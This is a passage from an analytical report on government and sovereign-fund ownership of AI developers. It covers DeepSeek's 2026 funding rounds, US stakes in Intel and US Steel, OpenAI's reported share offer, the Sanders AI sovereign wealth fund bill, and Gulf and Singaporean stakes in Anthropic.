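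The October round used a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, with a similar structure. Its managing partner is a consulting company of which Liang owns 99 per cent. When the investors came in, that company's share of the partnership's capital fell from 83.33 per cent to 0.0001 per cent, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The partnership is worth about 106 billion yuan, so this share is worth roughly 100,000 yuan, yet the company directs 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek's votes.

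The AI fund bought its shares directly from DeepSeek and seems to have paid nothing extra for voting rights or the freedom to sell its shares. 郑 puts the fund's June investment at about 980 million yuan, which matches the value of a 0.28 per cent stake in a company worth 350 billion yuan.

The fund may benefit more from a direct shareholder's right to information than from its votes. DeepSeek's main operating company is a limited liability company. Under China's Company Law, any shareholder of such a company, however small its stake, can copy the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports. It can also ask to inspect the accounting books, and the company may refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an improper purpose. Investors who hold their stake as limited partners have such rights only against their own partnership, whose books contain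 little besides a block of DeepSeek shares. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reported that investors in the October round were shown relatively little material about the company.

Listing would reduce the fund's access to DeepSeek's accounts and its freedom to sell its shares. DeepSeek must first become a joint-stock company, in which only shareholders who have held at least 3 per cent for 180 days can demand to inspect the accounting books. Chinese listing rules also generally require anyone who bought new shares in the 12 months before the application to keep them for three years from the purchase. If DeepSeek applies in the coming months, the fund would have to hold its shares until about the middle of 2029, when it could otherwise have sold them privately sooner.

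### How much the state owns

Based on the June figures, the fund could have bought at most 8.9 per cent of DeepSeek. The company raised about 51 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 350 billion, so investors bought at most 14.6 per cent of it (51 / 350). Liang supplied 20 billion, leaving 31 billion from all other investors together, or at most 8.9 per cent (31 / 350).

The company register shows that DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum that its shares represent, rose in July from 15 million yuan to 16.4475 million. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reports that Hangzhou Chengli held 8.52 per cent after the change and the AI fund 0.28 per cent. Their combined 8.8 per cent is just under the ceiling and accounts for all of the new capital, so any shares Liang received for his own 20 billion yuan must already have been in the original 15 million. If outsiders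 paid 31 billion yuan for 8.8 per cent, the company was worth 352 billion. That supports the valuation in the Korrun filing over the 400 billion that Jiang's source gave.

It is less clear whether the AI fund invested again in October, because the published lists of investors disagree. 杨's list of the 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan does not include the fund. But 东方财富网, citing The Information, reported that the fund had put in another 1 billion yuan, and *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026), also from 东方财富网, lists the fund as an investor.

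A second direct purchase would explain both accounts. DeepSeek's registered capital rose to 19.9187 million yuan in November, so the new capital made up 17.43 per cent of the company. Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.265 per cent, leaving about 0.16 per cent, which is what 1 billion yuan buys at a valuation of 615.5 billion. Dilution had meanwhile reduced the fund's June stake to about 0.23 per cent. If the fund bought the remainder, it now owns roughly 0.39 per cent of DeepSeek.

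The right-hand column of the table rests on this inference and on the registered capital.

| | After the June round | After the October round |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised in the round | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation including new money | About 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| State-linked part of the money raised | 2% | 27% |
| AI fund's direct holding, with votes | 0.28% | About 0.39% |
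| Held through Liang's partnerships | 8.52% | About 24.3% |
| Held by owners from before June | 91.2% | About 75.3% |

The state's economic interest grew far more than its votes. Several state-controlled companies joined the October partnership on the same terms as the other investors. China Mobile and an arm of the investment bank CITIC Securities each supplied 7.65 per cent of its capital. A fund linked to the insurer China Life supplied 4.78 per cent, China Telecom 2.87 per cent, two vehicles linked to the investment bank CICC 1.91 per cent between them, and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC 1.6 per cent. Together they hold about 26.5 per cent of the partnership, or 4.6 per cent of DeepSeek. Adding the AI fund brings state-linked holdings in DeepSeek to about 5 per cent. Tencent, a private company, has about 4 per cent from the two rounds, also without votes.

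Even the 5 per cent is probably too low, because some of the venture capital funds in the partnerships have state investors of their own. 证券时报 counted Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and several other banks among DeepSeek's indirect owners, through a national fund for green development. Outsiders cannot trace every layer of ownership in these funds.

### State money elsewhere in Chinese technology

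DeepSeek raised a smaller share of its capital from the state than is usual in China. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data from the firm Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. The state-linked share of DeepSeek's two rounds together was about 19 per cent. The figures are not quite comparable, because much of the committed capital reaches start-ups through privately managed funds and would not count as state money in DeepSeek's figures, but the gap is still wide. Chen attributes the state's growing role partly to the retreat of Western venture capital and private Chinese wealth, which leaves many founders with few other sources of funding. Liang, by contrast, had his own fortune and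 more willing investors than he could use.

Much of the state's money moves through government guidance funds. A ministry, province or city puts money into a fund, often alongside private investors, and a professional manager picks the companies. Local governments have commonly required the manager to invest some multiple of their contribution locally, because they want jobs, tax revenue and offices. In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments not to create such funds to lure companies, and encouraged them to relax these requirements. It also wanted officials to tolerate more losses, since a manager who may be blamed for every failed investment will avoid young companies.

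Zhipu, now listed in Hong Kong, took money from state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai in 2025 alone. It has obligations to all four cities, but they compete with one another, and none represents the central government. The AI fund is a national body, so its single vote at DeepSeek carries more political weight than the size of its stake suggests.

Golden shares are a different instrument, which Chinese officials have used mainly to supervise online content. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State entities acquired similar 1 per cent stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. The stakes were in the domestic units that hold the licences and run the services, not in the parent companies that foreign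 investors own.

These cases suggest that even a 0.39 per cent stake could matter. At ByteDance, a 1 per cent stake came with a third of the seats on a subsidiary's board. No report mentions a director or veto for the AI fund at DeepSeek, but their agreement is not public, and a company register would not normally show a contractual veto.

Communist Party organisations extend to more companies than any of these shareholdings do. Party rules require an organisation in every company with three or more party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its work. In a private company, the party organisation usually has no formal vote on business decisions, and its influence varies a great deal. In state-owned companies such as China Mobile, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does.

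### Shanghai or Hong Kong

DeepSeek has chosen the STAR Market, the technology section of the Shanghai Stock Exchange. It hired CITIC Securities to prepare the offering, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report from September. Before a company can apply, a securities firm must coach its directors and main shareholders in their legal duties and improve its internal controls. This coaching normally takes at least three months. Reports differ on the timing, and DeepSeek has confirmed none of them. Some put the start of the process before the end of 2026, others put the application in 2027, and the Wall Street Journal wrote of a possible listing early that year.

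Hong Kong investors valued Zhipu at $95 billion in mid-June, according to Jiang, well above DeepSeek's price at the time, so a weak market there cannot explain the preference for Shanghai. Raising money in Hong Kong would also have made it easier for DeepSeek to pay for the expensive American chips it wants, because a company can spend Hong Kong dollars abroad far more easily than yuan, which are subject to capital controls.

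Listing in Shanghai has other advantages. Investors there are overwhelmingly Chinese, since foreigners can buy only through special channels and may together hold no more than 30 per cent of a listed company. This would help DeepSeek avoid questions about who owns it, which matter because it is at the centre of the rivalry with the United States. The STAR Market also admits unprofitable companies that meet other tests, and lets founders hold shares with extra votes. DeepSeek could probably qualify on its sales. 东方财富网, citing information from an investor meeting, reported that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year. The October valuation is still about 90 times revenue.

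A listing in either Shanghai or Hong Kong needs the Chinese state's approval. In Shanghai, the exchange reviews the application and the China Securities Regulatory Commission then decides whether to register the offering. For a Hong Kong listing, the commission can consult other ministries and refuse approval on national security grounds. A Shanghai listing could also let the AI fund add to its holding at the IPO, because a company can reserve part of a STAR Market offering for strategic investors, and large national funds are eligible.

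CITIC Securities earns a fee for bringing DeepSeek to market and, through its investment arm, now owns about 1.3 per cent of the company by value. The firm is state-controlled, so people who answer to the state will help decide what DeepSeek's prospectus contains. But CITIC's own money is in the partnership that Liang runs, and it would benefit financially from a quick listing at a high price.

### A new lever, or Liang's company as before

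On one reading, Beijing has used a small investment to gain access to a leading developer and a way to influence it. The AI fund was the only outside investor with votes, it is entitled to company documents, and it came back in October. China Mobile and China Telecom have no votes, but they can offer DeepSeek data centres and customers. Officials can now try to influence the company through a shareholder, and Liang might hesitate to offend investors he will need again.

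The distribution of votes supports the opposite reading. If the pre-June owners vote with Liang, as seems likely given that Fan and Li name High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner, he controls about 99.6 per cent of the votes. Changing the articles of a Chinese limited liability company takes two thirds of the votes, so blocking a change takes more than a third. The fund has less than an eightieth of the votes it would need to block one. Even a 10 per cent share issue at the IPO, followed by the sale of every share in the two partnerships, would leave the pre-June owners with about 68 per cent.

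Liang also seemed to have little to fear from his investors. He delayed a round of tens of billions of yuan partly because he was annoyed. 杨 reported that DeepSeek vetted the backers behind the funds, turned away one whom several fund managers wanted, and told investors who asked for better terms that almost nothing was negotiable. One state-owned investor stayed out of the October round because its own requirements kept it from joining the partnership structure. If state ownership alone had been enough to win direct shares, that investor would presumably have got them. The AI fund's exception looks like a concession to one national institution, and Liang gave up very little by making it.

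He may also have gained from it. Having a national fund as a shareholder is a sign to ministries, banks and state-owned customers that DeepSeek has high-level approval, and state-linked investors' share of the money rose from 2 per cent in June to 27 per cent in October. The fund may have attracted the others, but their eagerness to join the most sought-after AI deal in China could also explain the increase.

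The second reading fits the evidence better, at least on ownership. DeepSeek is still not independent of the state. The authorities can withhold permission to list, refuse to clear a chatbot for public release or discourage purchases of foreign chips, and they could do all of this before the AI fund owned any shares. A vote of 0.39 per cent adds almost nothing to these powers. Access to company documents adds somewhat more, because officials who can already give orders may not know enough about a developer's work to give useful ones. Officials would learn what DeepSeek spends and plans from its accounts and board resolutions, though probably not what an unreleased model can do.

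DeepSeek's prospectus could change this assessment. Chinese listing rules require a company to disclose who bought its shares in the year before the application, at what price and why. A prospectus also normally states who nominated each director. If the AI fund has nominated a director, its position at DeepSeek is closer to the golden share at ByteDance than to an ordinary 0.39 per cent investment.

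## US government company stakes and the proposals to extend them to AI developers

By early December 2026, no American frontier developer had announced a transfer of shares to the US government, but the government had acquired stakes in many other companies. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, counted 30 equity or near-equity deals by July, worth about $26.7 billion. These deals are the best guide to what terms officials might seek from an AI developer and how much the public would learn about those terms.

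### Intel, US Steel and the quantum companies

The Commerce Department owns 9.9 per cent of Intel but has little say in the company. It has no board seat and no right to unpublished information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. This agreement helps Intel's management, because if another investor tried to replace the directors, nearly a tenth of the votes would normally back them.

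The department received about two thirds of the shares when the deal closed. A third party holds the rest in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The department also dropped the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion of earlier grants, which could have returned some of that money to the public. In effect, it gave up rules on how Intel used public money in exchange for shares. The stake has been a very good investment, worth $42 billion in July 2026 against $8.9 billion in grants. But a high share price does not oblige Intel to build anything. Only the government's warrants work a little like a condition, because they discourage Intel from selling its factories. The department can use them only if Intel's holding in its chip-making business falls below 51 per cent.

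The US Steel deal gave the government control over some company decisions but no claim on profits. In June 2025, the government received a single golden share, for which it paid nothing, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The legal basis was a national security agreement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president block foreign takeovers. The share lets the government veto moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cutting promised investment, sending production abroad and closing certain plants. It also lets the president appoint one director. The company's charter gives the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is in office, and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

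In September 2025 the golden share led US Steel to drop a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to press reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the chief executive that the government would use its veto. The share has no economic value, but it gives the government a power over factory decisions that the Intel stake does not.

The Commerce Department announced nine stakes in quantum computing companies in a single week in 2026. Roytburg described them as closer to term sheets than to signed agreements. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal but usually binds neither side, so prices and voting rights could still change. The legal basis is probably the CHIPS Act again, because the department controls that law's research money. If so, the lawsuit over the Intel stake threatens these deals too.

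| | Intel | US Steel | Quantum computing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | June 2025 | 2026 |
| Legal basis | CHIPS Act, which a shareholder disputes in court | Defense Production Act | Probably the CHIPS Act |
| Price | $20.47 a share, in grants | None | Unclear in July 2026 |
| Votes | With the board on most matters | Veto over listed decisions | Unclear in July 2026 |
| Board seats | None | One | Unclear in July 2026 |
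| Conditions | Part of the shares depends on Pentagon milestones | Nippon Steel must keep its investment promises | Unclear in July 2026 |

### Disclosure, budgets and the president's own shares

No official register lists all the government's company stakes. Roytburg traced 17 deals to the Commerce Department, seven to Defense, two to Energy and six to the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad. These counts add up to 32, but some deals presumably involve more than one agency and are counted more than once. Jonathan Hillman, who maintains the fullest public list for the Council on Foreign Relations, called the announced deals "only the tip of the iceberg".

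Intel's filings with the market regulator set out the terms of its deal, but no such filings exist for the government's stakes in private companies such as Vulcan Elements and xLight.

Federal budget rules, written mostly for grants and loans, treat a share purchase as spending and have hardly any way to record the returns, according to research by William Henagan of the Council on Foreign Relations. No budget document therefore shows the $33 billion gain on Intel. A donated stake would involve no spending, so under the same rules it might not appear in the budget until the government sold the shares or received a dividend.

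Ethics filings show that accounts in Trump's own name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after his administration's stake had sent the price up. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says that his children manage his assets in a trust. He still has a conflict of interest, because his officials decide on Intel's contracts and export licences, and he gains when those decisions help the company. The main criminal statute on conflicts of interest does not apply to presidents.

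Congress set up closer oversight for an earlier portfolio. When it created the $700 billion bank rescue fund in 2008, it also established a special inspector general who reported every quarter, an oversight panel and regular audits. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers were not learning what the banks did with the money. None of this oversight covers today's holdings, although Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett called the Intel deal "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

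### OpenAI's proposal, from April to July

OpenAI was the first developer to suggest that the government should own part of the AI industry. It pitched the idea to officials in 2025, according to Semafor, and published a version in April 2026 in a policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no shares. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that Altman's model was a mixture of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts. The Alaska fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Congress created Trump Accounts in 2025 as savings accounts for children.

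The comparison with Alaska has a weakness, because a fund that holds donated AI shares would keep all its money in one industry. Alaska's fund turns oil money into a broad portfolio, so residents depend less on oil than they otherwise would.

The private pitch became public in the first week of June, when the news site NOTUS reported it and other papers confirmed it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that Trump then told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. Axios' *Trump* (2026) also reported a political motive. Trump said that if people benefited from AI, "they're gonna like it better". Neither he nor OpenAI said how large the stakes would be. Industry sources quoted in Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) guessed at 1 to 5 per cent,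 which the companies would donate.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the donated shares into Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, Semafor reported. This choice would largely determine how much control the state gets. Officials would have no block of votes to cast if households owned the shares through savings accounts, but a sovereign fund would give them one unless the shares were non-voting. The administration had dropped plans for a general sovereign wealth fund in 2025 because of concern about the national debt, but donated shares would avoid that objection.

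The 5 per cent figure for the proposed government stake in OpenAI first appeared in a Financial Times report at the start of July. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early, and a source for Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* called them "very preliminary". OpenAI has published no offer, so press reports are the only source for the size of the gift, and nobody has reported whether the shares would carry voting rights.

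OpenAI executives reportedly wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give similar stakes, though Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that any had agreed. OpenAI has good reason to want this, because if it alone gave a stake, its owners would bear the whole cost while every developer would benefit from more favourable public opinion. A matching 5 per cent stake in Anthropic was worth about $48 billion at its last private valuation.

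Anthropic has supported the aim of these proposals more than their method. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, governments could fund long-term income support by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own. Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund. This somewhat overstates its support, because Anthropic included such funds in its policy papers but did not offer its own shares. By early July it had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

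Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had given the idea "a cold shoulder", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not discussed it with the White House. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought it more likely to win the administration's favour than to benefit the public. This suspicion is reasonable because the White House was then deciding when OpenAI could release its strongest models widely, but OpenAI had been promoting the idea long before that.

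Two Republican senators also had doubts. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher". John Kennedy of Louisiana raised concerns at a Banking Committee hearing and said of AI executives, "I trust them like I trust the rest-stop bathroom." Their views matter because OpenAI's gift would probably need a vote in Congress.

### Could the government accept the shares?

OpenAI and Anthropic have no federal grants like Intel's that the government could convert into shares. Of the agencies that now own shares, only the Development Finance Corporation has clear authority from Congress to own them, and Congress intended that authority for projects such as ports in developing countries. Axios concluded that a deal with the AI developers would probably require an act of Congress.

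Even if a company donated its shares, so that the government needed no money to buy them, the government would still need legal authority to accept them. The Treasury may accept donated shares only on condition that it sells them and uses the proceeds to reduce the national debt, so it could not keep them in a lasting fund. The Commerce Department may accept gifts of property, but only to help with its own work. A sympathetic department might interpret that power broadly enough to hold some OpenAI shares. It still could not send the dividends to citizens unless Congress appropriated the money, as the Constitution requires for any spending from the Treasury.

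Bessent's plan would conflict with a different rule, which allows Trump Accounts to invest only in low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American shares. Congress would have to change the law before an account could hold OpenAI shares directly. But if OpenAI lists and joins a major index, the accounts will own a little of it through those funds, without a gift or a new law.

### What the Sanders bill would require

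Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, published the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. The bill rests on a moral argument, set out in its findings, that AI derives its value from humanity's books, art, code and conversations, so the public should share in the wealth. This is a serious reason for the public to receive something, but it does not explain why the right amount is half, and the findings include no calculation.

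The tax would apply to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI business. Four kinds of activity count:

- running AI data centres, including most large modern ones with liquid cooling or very high power per rack
- making chips, computers or network equipment for such centres
- developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations
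- researching or making advanced robots

The computing threshold limits the third category to large models, but the other three cover many companies that are not frontier developers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) named Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as companies that would have to pay. The definition is not limited to American companies, so read literally, it covers the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, though Congress would struggle to make a company in Taiwan issue shares to the Treasury.

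A covered company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of each class of shares. If the founders hold shares with ten votes each, the Treasury would receive the same number of ten-vote shares, and so hold half the votes as well as half the value. The law would override any limit in the company's charter and any right of shareholders to approve new shares.

This rule does not work for some companies. Anthropic, for example, would apparently have to give the Treasury a copy of the single share that carries its founders' 50.1 per cent of the votes, but two shares cannot both carry a majority. Treasury officials would have to resolve the conflict by regulation.

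Whenever the company later issued more shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number, which would make it expensive to raise money. If a covered company worth $100 billion, half owned by the state, sold $20 billion of new shares at a fair price, it would then be worth $120 billion. The state would still have to own half, or $60 billion, and the new investors would own the $20 billion they paid for. The earlier private owners' stake would fall from $50 billion to $40 billion, a loss of 50 cents for every dollar raised. They would bear a similar cost when staff received shares as pay. This would have little effect on Nvidia, which finances itself from profits, but a large effect on OpenAI, which was trying to raise up to $20 billion in December 2026.

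The bill also requires each AI business to separate from other kinds of business within 90 days. An AI business could not own or finance other kinds of business, share directors with them, or belong to a company that owns one. Google would have to spin off its AI operations. Taken literally, the rule would also force Microsoft to sell its large stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon to sell their stakes in Anthropic, within the same 90 days. Sales of that size would push prices down just as the state received its half.

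### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the voting rights. The president would appoint its seven members for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. Four members, including the chair, would come from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader, and the other three from lists supplied by the Speaker of the House. Five seats would be for specialists in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and national security or public safety.

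*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the lists as bipartisan, but the bill requires only limited consultation between the parties. The majority leader and the Speaker must consult the senior opposition member of a committee on the five specialist seats, but they need not follow the advice. They need not consult anyone on the chair and vice-chair. If one party holds both chambers, its leaders would write every list. A stronger protection is the limit of four members from any one party, though that could still give one party a majority of the commission.

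The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. This protection may be weak, because the Supreme Court has in recent years reduced Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal. Without this protection, a president could threaten to dismiss commissioners who voted against the president's wishes, and would then control half the votes in every large American AI company.

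Under Sanders's bill, the commission would use its votes to elect "the largest number" of representatives to each company's board that the fund's shares entitle it to elect. That may be far more than a number in proportion to the state's holding, which is how Reason interpreted the bill. In an ordinary American board election, the candidates with the most votes win. A shareholder with half of all votes could usually fill every seat, because some of the other shareholders never vote. The bill might therefore let the commission run the companies, although Sanders speaks of blocking harmful decisions.

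These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even against the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. Commissioners and their close families could not own shares in a covered company, and commissioners could not work for such a company for five years after leaving the commission.

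### How Sanders reaches $7 trillion

Sanders's office says the fund would be worth $7 trillion "at current valuations" but doesn't list the companies. The fund would own half of each, so together they must be worth about $14 trillion. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were worth roughly $3.6 trillion in total in mid-2026, including SpaceX's rocket business, so half of them would bring the fund only $1.8 trillion. About three quarters of the estimate must therefore come from other companies. Half of Nvidia, whose market value passed $5 trillion in October 2025, could add $2.5 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from the AI businesses of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and nobody knows what those would be worth as separate companies.

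The estimate also assumes that the companies would keep their value after the state took half their shares. It does not account for the cost of raising money, the forced separations or directors who may put other goals ahead of profit, all of which would lower each company's value.

The promised payment is based on 5% of the estimated $7 trillion, which is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. But the bill only authorises Congress to spend such a sum each year. Congress would still have to vote for the spending, and could use the money for housing or health care instead of cheques.

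The source of the cash is unclear. Sanders told reporters that it would come from dividends, but acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. The fund would receive half of all dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to get $350 billion. S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

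The fund could sell shares instead. Roll Call reported that the bill forbids this, though the text states only that no payment "shall require the sale" of shares. If the fund sold 5 per cent of its remaining shares each year, it would own about 30 per cent of each company after ten years and have lost much of the control that Sanders wants.

### Objections to the bill, and the replies

Critics of the bill object most to political control. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warned that companies might choose AI suppliers for their ties to the White House instead of their products, and that other directors would vote with the state's representatives for fear of retribution. The Intel negotiations suggest that this fear is realistic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, called the bill "the most hideous form of crony capitalism". Sanders answers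 that a few executives already make decisions that affect everyone, and that the commission's decisions "will be accountable to the public, which we do not have right now". How well this answers the critics depends on the commission's independence, which the rules for choosing its members only partly protect.

Reason says the bill's two purposes contradict each other. If the directors act against their companies' financial interests, the companies will earn less and the fund will have less to pay out. The purposes do conflict, but the bill can still be coherent, because a government may reasonably accept lower returns in exchange for safety, as it does when it limits oil drilling on public land. Sanders should then promise less money, or at least say that the $1,000 depends on the commission rarely using its powers.

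Critics quoted by The Center Square expect AI companies to move abroad. To counter this, the bill would treat a foreign company that takes over an American AI developer as American for tax if the developer's old shareholders owned most of the foreign company. It would do the same if managers ran the company mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there. These rules would cover an existing developer that moved only its legal address. They would not stop researchers from leaving to found a new company in London or Toronto, which might matter more over a decade.

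A court could also strike the tax down. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional. They could argue that it takes private property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill labels it an excise, a tax on an activity, to avoid that requirement. Courts seldom treat a tax as a seizure of property, but they have never ruled on one that gives the government half the votes in a company.

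Some critics would prefer an ordinary tax. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM," and others have suggested taxing AI output or taking a percentage of pre-tax income. An ordinary tax raises money without giving officials votes or a reason to push up the share price. But a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that is losing money, even if its value grows by hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas shares gain value as the company does. A state that wants only revenue could take non-voting shares and sell them gradually. Sanders would not accept that. He told reporters that he wanted to go further than Altman and give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

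### The offer and the bill compared

The American public is the stated beneficiary of both OpenAI's reported offer and the Sanders bill, but the two differ on nearly everything else. Altman and Sanders have discussed their plans with each other, according to Fortune, but no joint proposal followed.

| | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5% of OpenAI, perhaps matched by others | 50% of every covered company |
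| Estimated value | $42.6 billion for OpenAI alone | $7 trillion |
| Consent | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Votes | Not disclosed | Half of all votes, with board seats |
| Beneficiaries | The public, through a fund or savings accounts | The public, through cash or services that Congress chooses |
| New law needed | Probably | Yes |
| Position in December 2026 | No agreement announced | Not enacted |

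Both plans depend on Congress. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and it will lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027, after which someone would have to reintroduce it. OpenAI's gift would require less of the companies, but Lummis's and Kennedy's doubts suggest that it has no secure majority either. The administration could instead try to accept the shares without a new law, as it did with Intel, but it would risk a similar lawsuit.

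At the end of August the Congressional Research Service wrote that the White House had released no details of its discussions as of July. On 29 September Trump brought the leading companies together to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). OpenAI signed, as did Anthropic, Google and Meta, the companies OpenAI had reportedly wanted as fellow donors. The accord is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Its terms, as set out by Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, include no transfer of shares and no public fund, though the meeting would have been an obvious occasion to announce a share plan. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The accord mentions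 possible future laws only vaguely.

Talks about shares may have continued in private, and OpenAI, which is still unlisted, would not have to announce an agreement at once.

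## Sovereign wealth funds and national AI champions in other countries

Several foreign governments already own stakes in American frontier AI developers. Funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Singapore and Saudi Arabia have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, mostly in private rounds alongside ordinary investors. France, Canada and South Korea have instead backed domestic developers.

### What the foreign funds hold

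Abu Dhabi invests in AI developers through MGX, a company founded by the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three direct competitors.

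MGX invests outside money alongside Abu Dhabi's. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, described its nearly $50 billion fund as the emirate's first to rely on outside investors. According to 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, these investors include pension funds and other sovereign funds. The manager of such a fund normally votes all the shares the fund holds, so MGX may have more votes in a developer than Abu Dhabi's own money would have bought.

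MGX has not published what percentage of Anthropic it owns, but its reported gain allows an estimate. A spokesperson put the unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the first-day closing price of $97.17 a share. The stake must have been worth more than the gain, so MGX held at least 206 million shares, or about 1.6 per cent of those issued. If its shares had tripled in value on average, it held about 2.3 per cent. By 24 November the fall in the share price had reduced the gain by at least $3 billion.

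Most of that gain probably came from early purchases. In February 2026 MGX was negotiating to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), but even $900 million invested then would have gained only about $3 billion. In 2024 a Mubadala company had bought roughly $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If some of those shares later passed to MGX, they would explain much of the rest.

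Singapore has two state investors, GIC, which manages much of the country's reserves, and Temasek, a state-owned investment company. GIC was a significant investor when Anthropic (2025) raised $13 billion that September. In February GIC (2026) announced that it had led the next round with the investment firm Coatue. It co-led another in May, joined by Temasek and MGX, according to a release from GIC (2026). Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, put the gain on GIC's early investment at roughly fifteenfold. Shares bought in September 2025 could have risen at most eightfold by the IPO, so if that figure is right, GIC must also have bought some earlier at a lower price.

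The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's funding rounds in September 2025 and February 2026. Hills's *Anthropic Closes $30 Billion Series G at $380 Billion Valuation* lists it among the major participants in the second. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it. Humain's xAI shares became SpaceX shares, which made up about 0.25 per cent of the combined company.

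| Fund | Developer | Reported purchases | Valuation of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI | October 2024; co-led March 2026 round | $157 billion; $852 billion |
| MGX | Anthropic | Co-led February 2026 round; May 2026; IPO | $380 billion; $965 billion; about $1.5 trillion |
| MGX | xAI | January 2026 | About $230 billion |
| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | September 2025; led February 2026 round; co-led May 2026 round | $183 billion; $380 billion; $965 billion |
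| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | September 2025; February 2026 | $183 billion; $380 billion |
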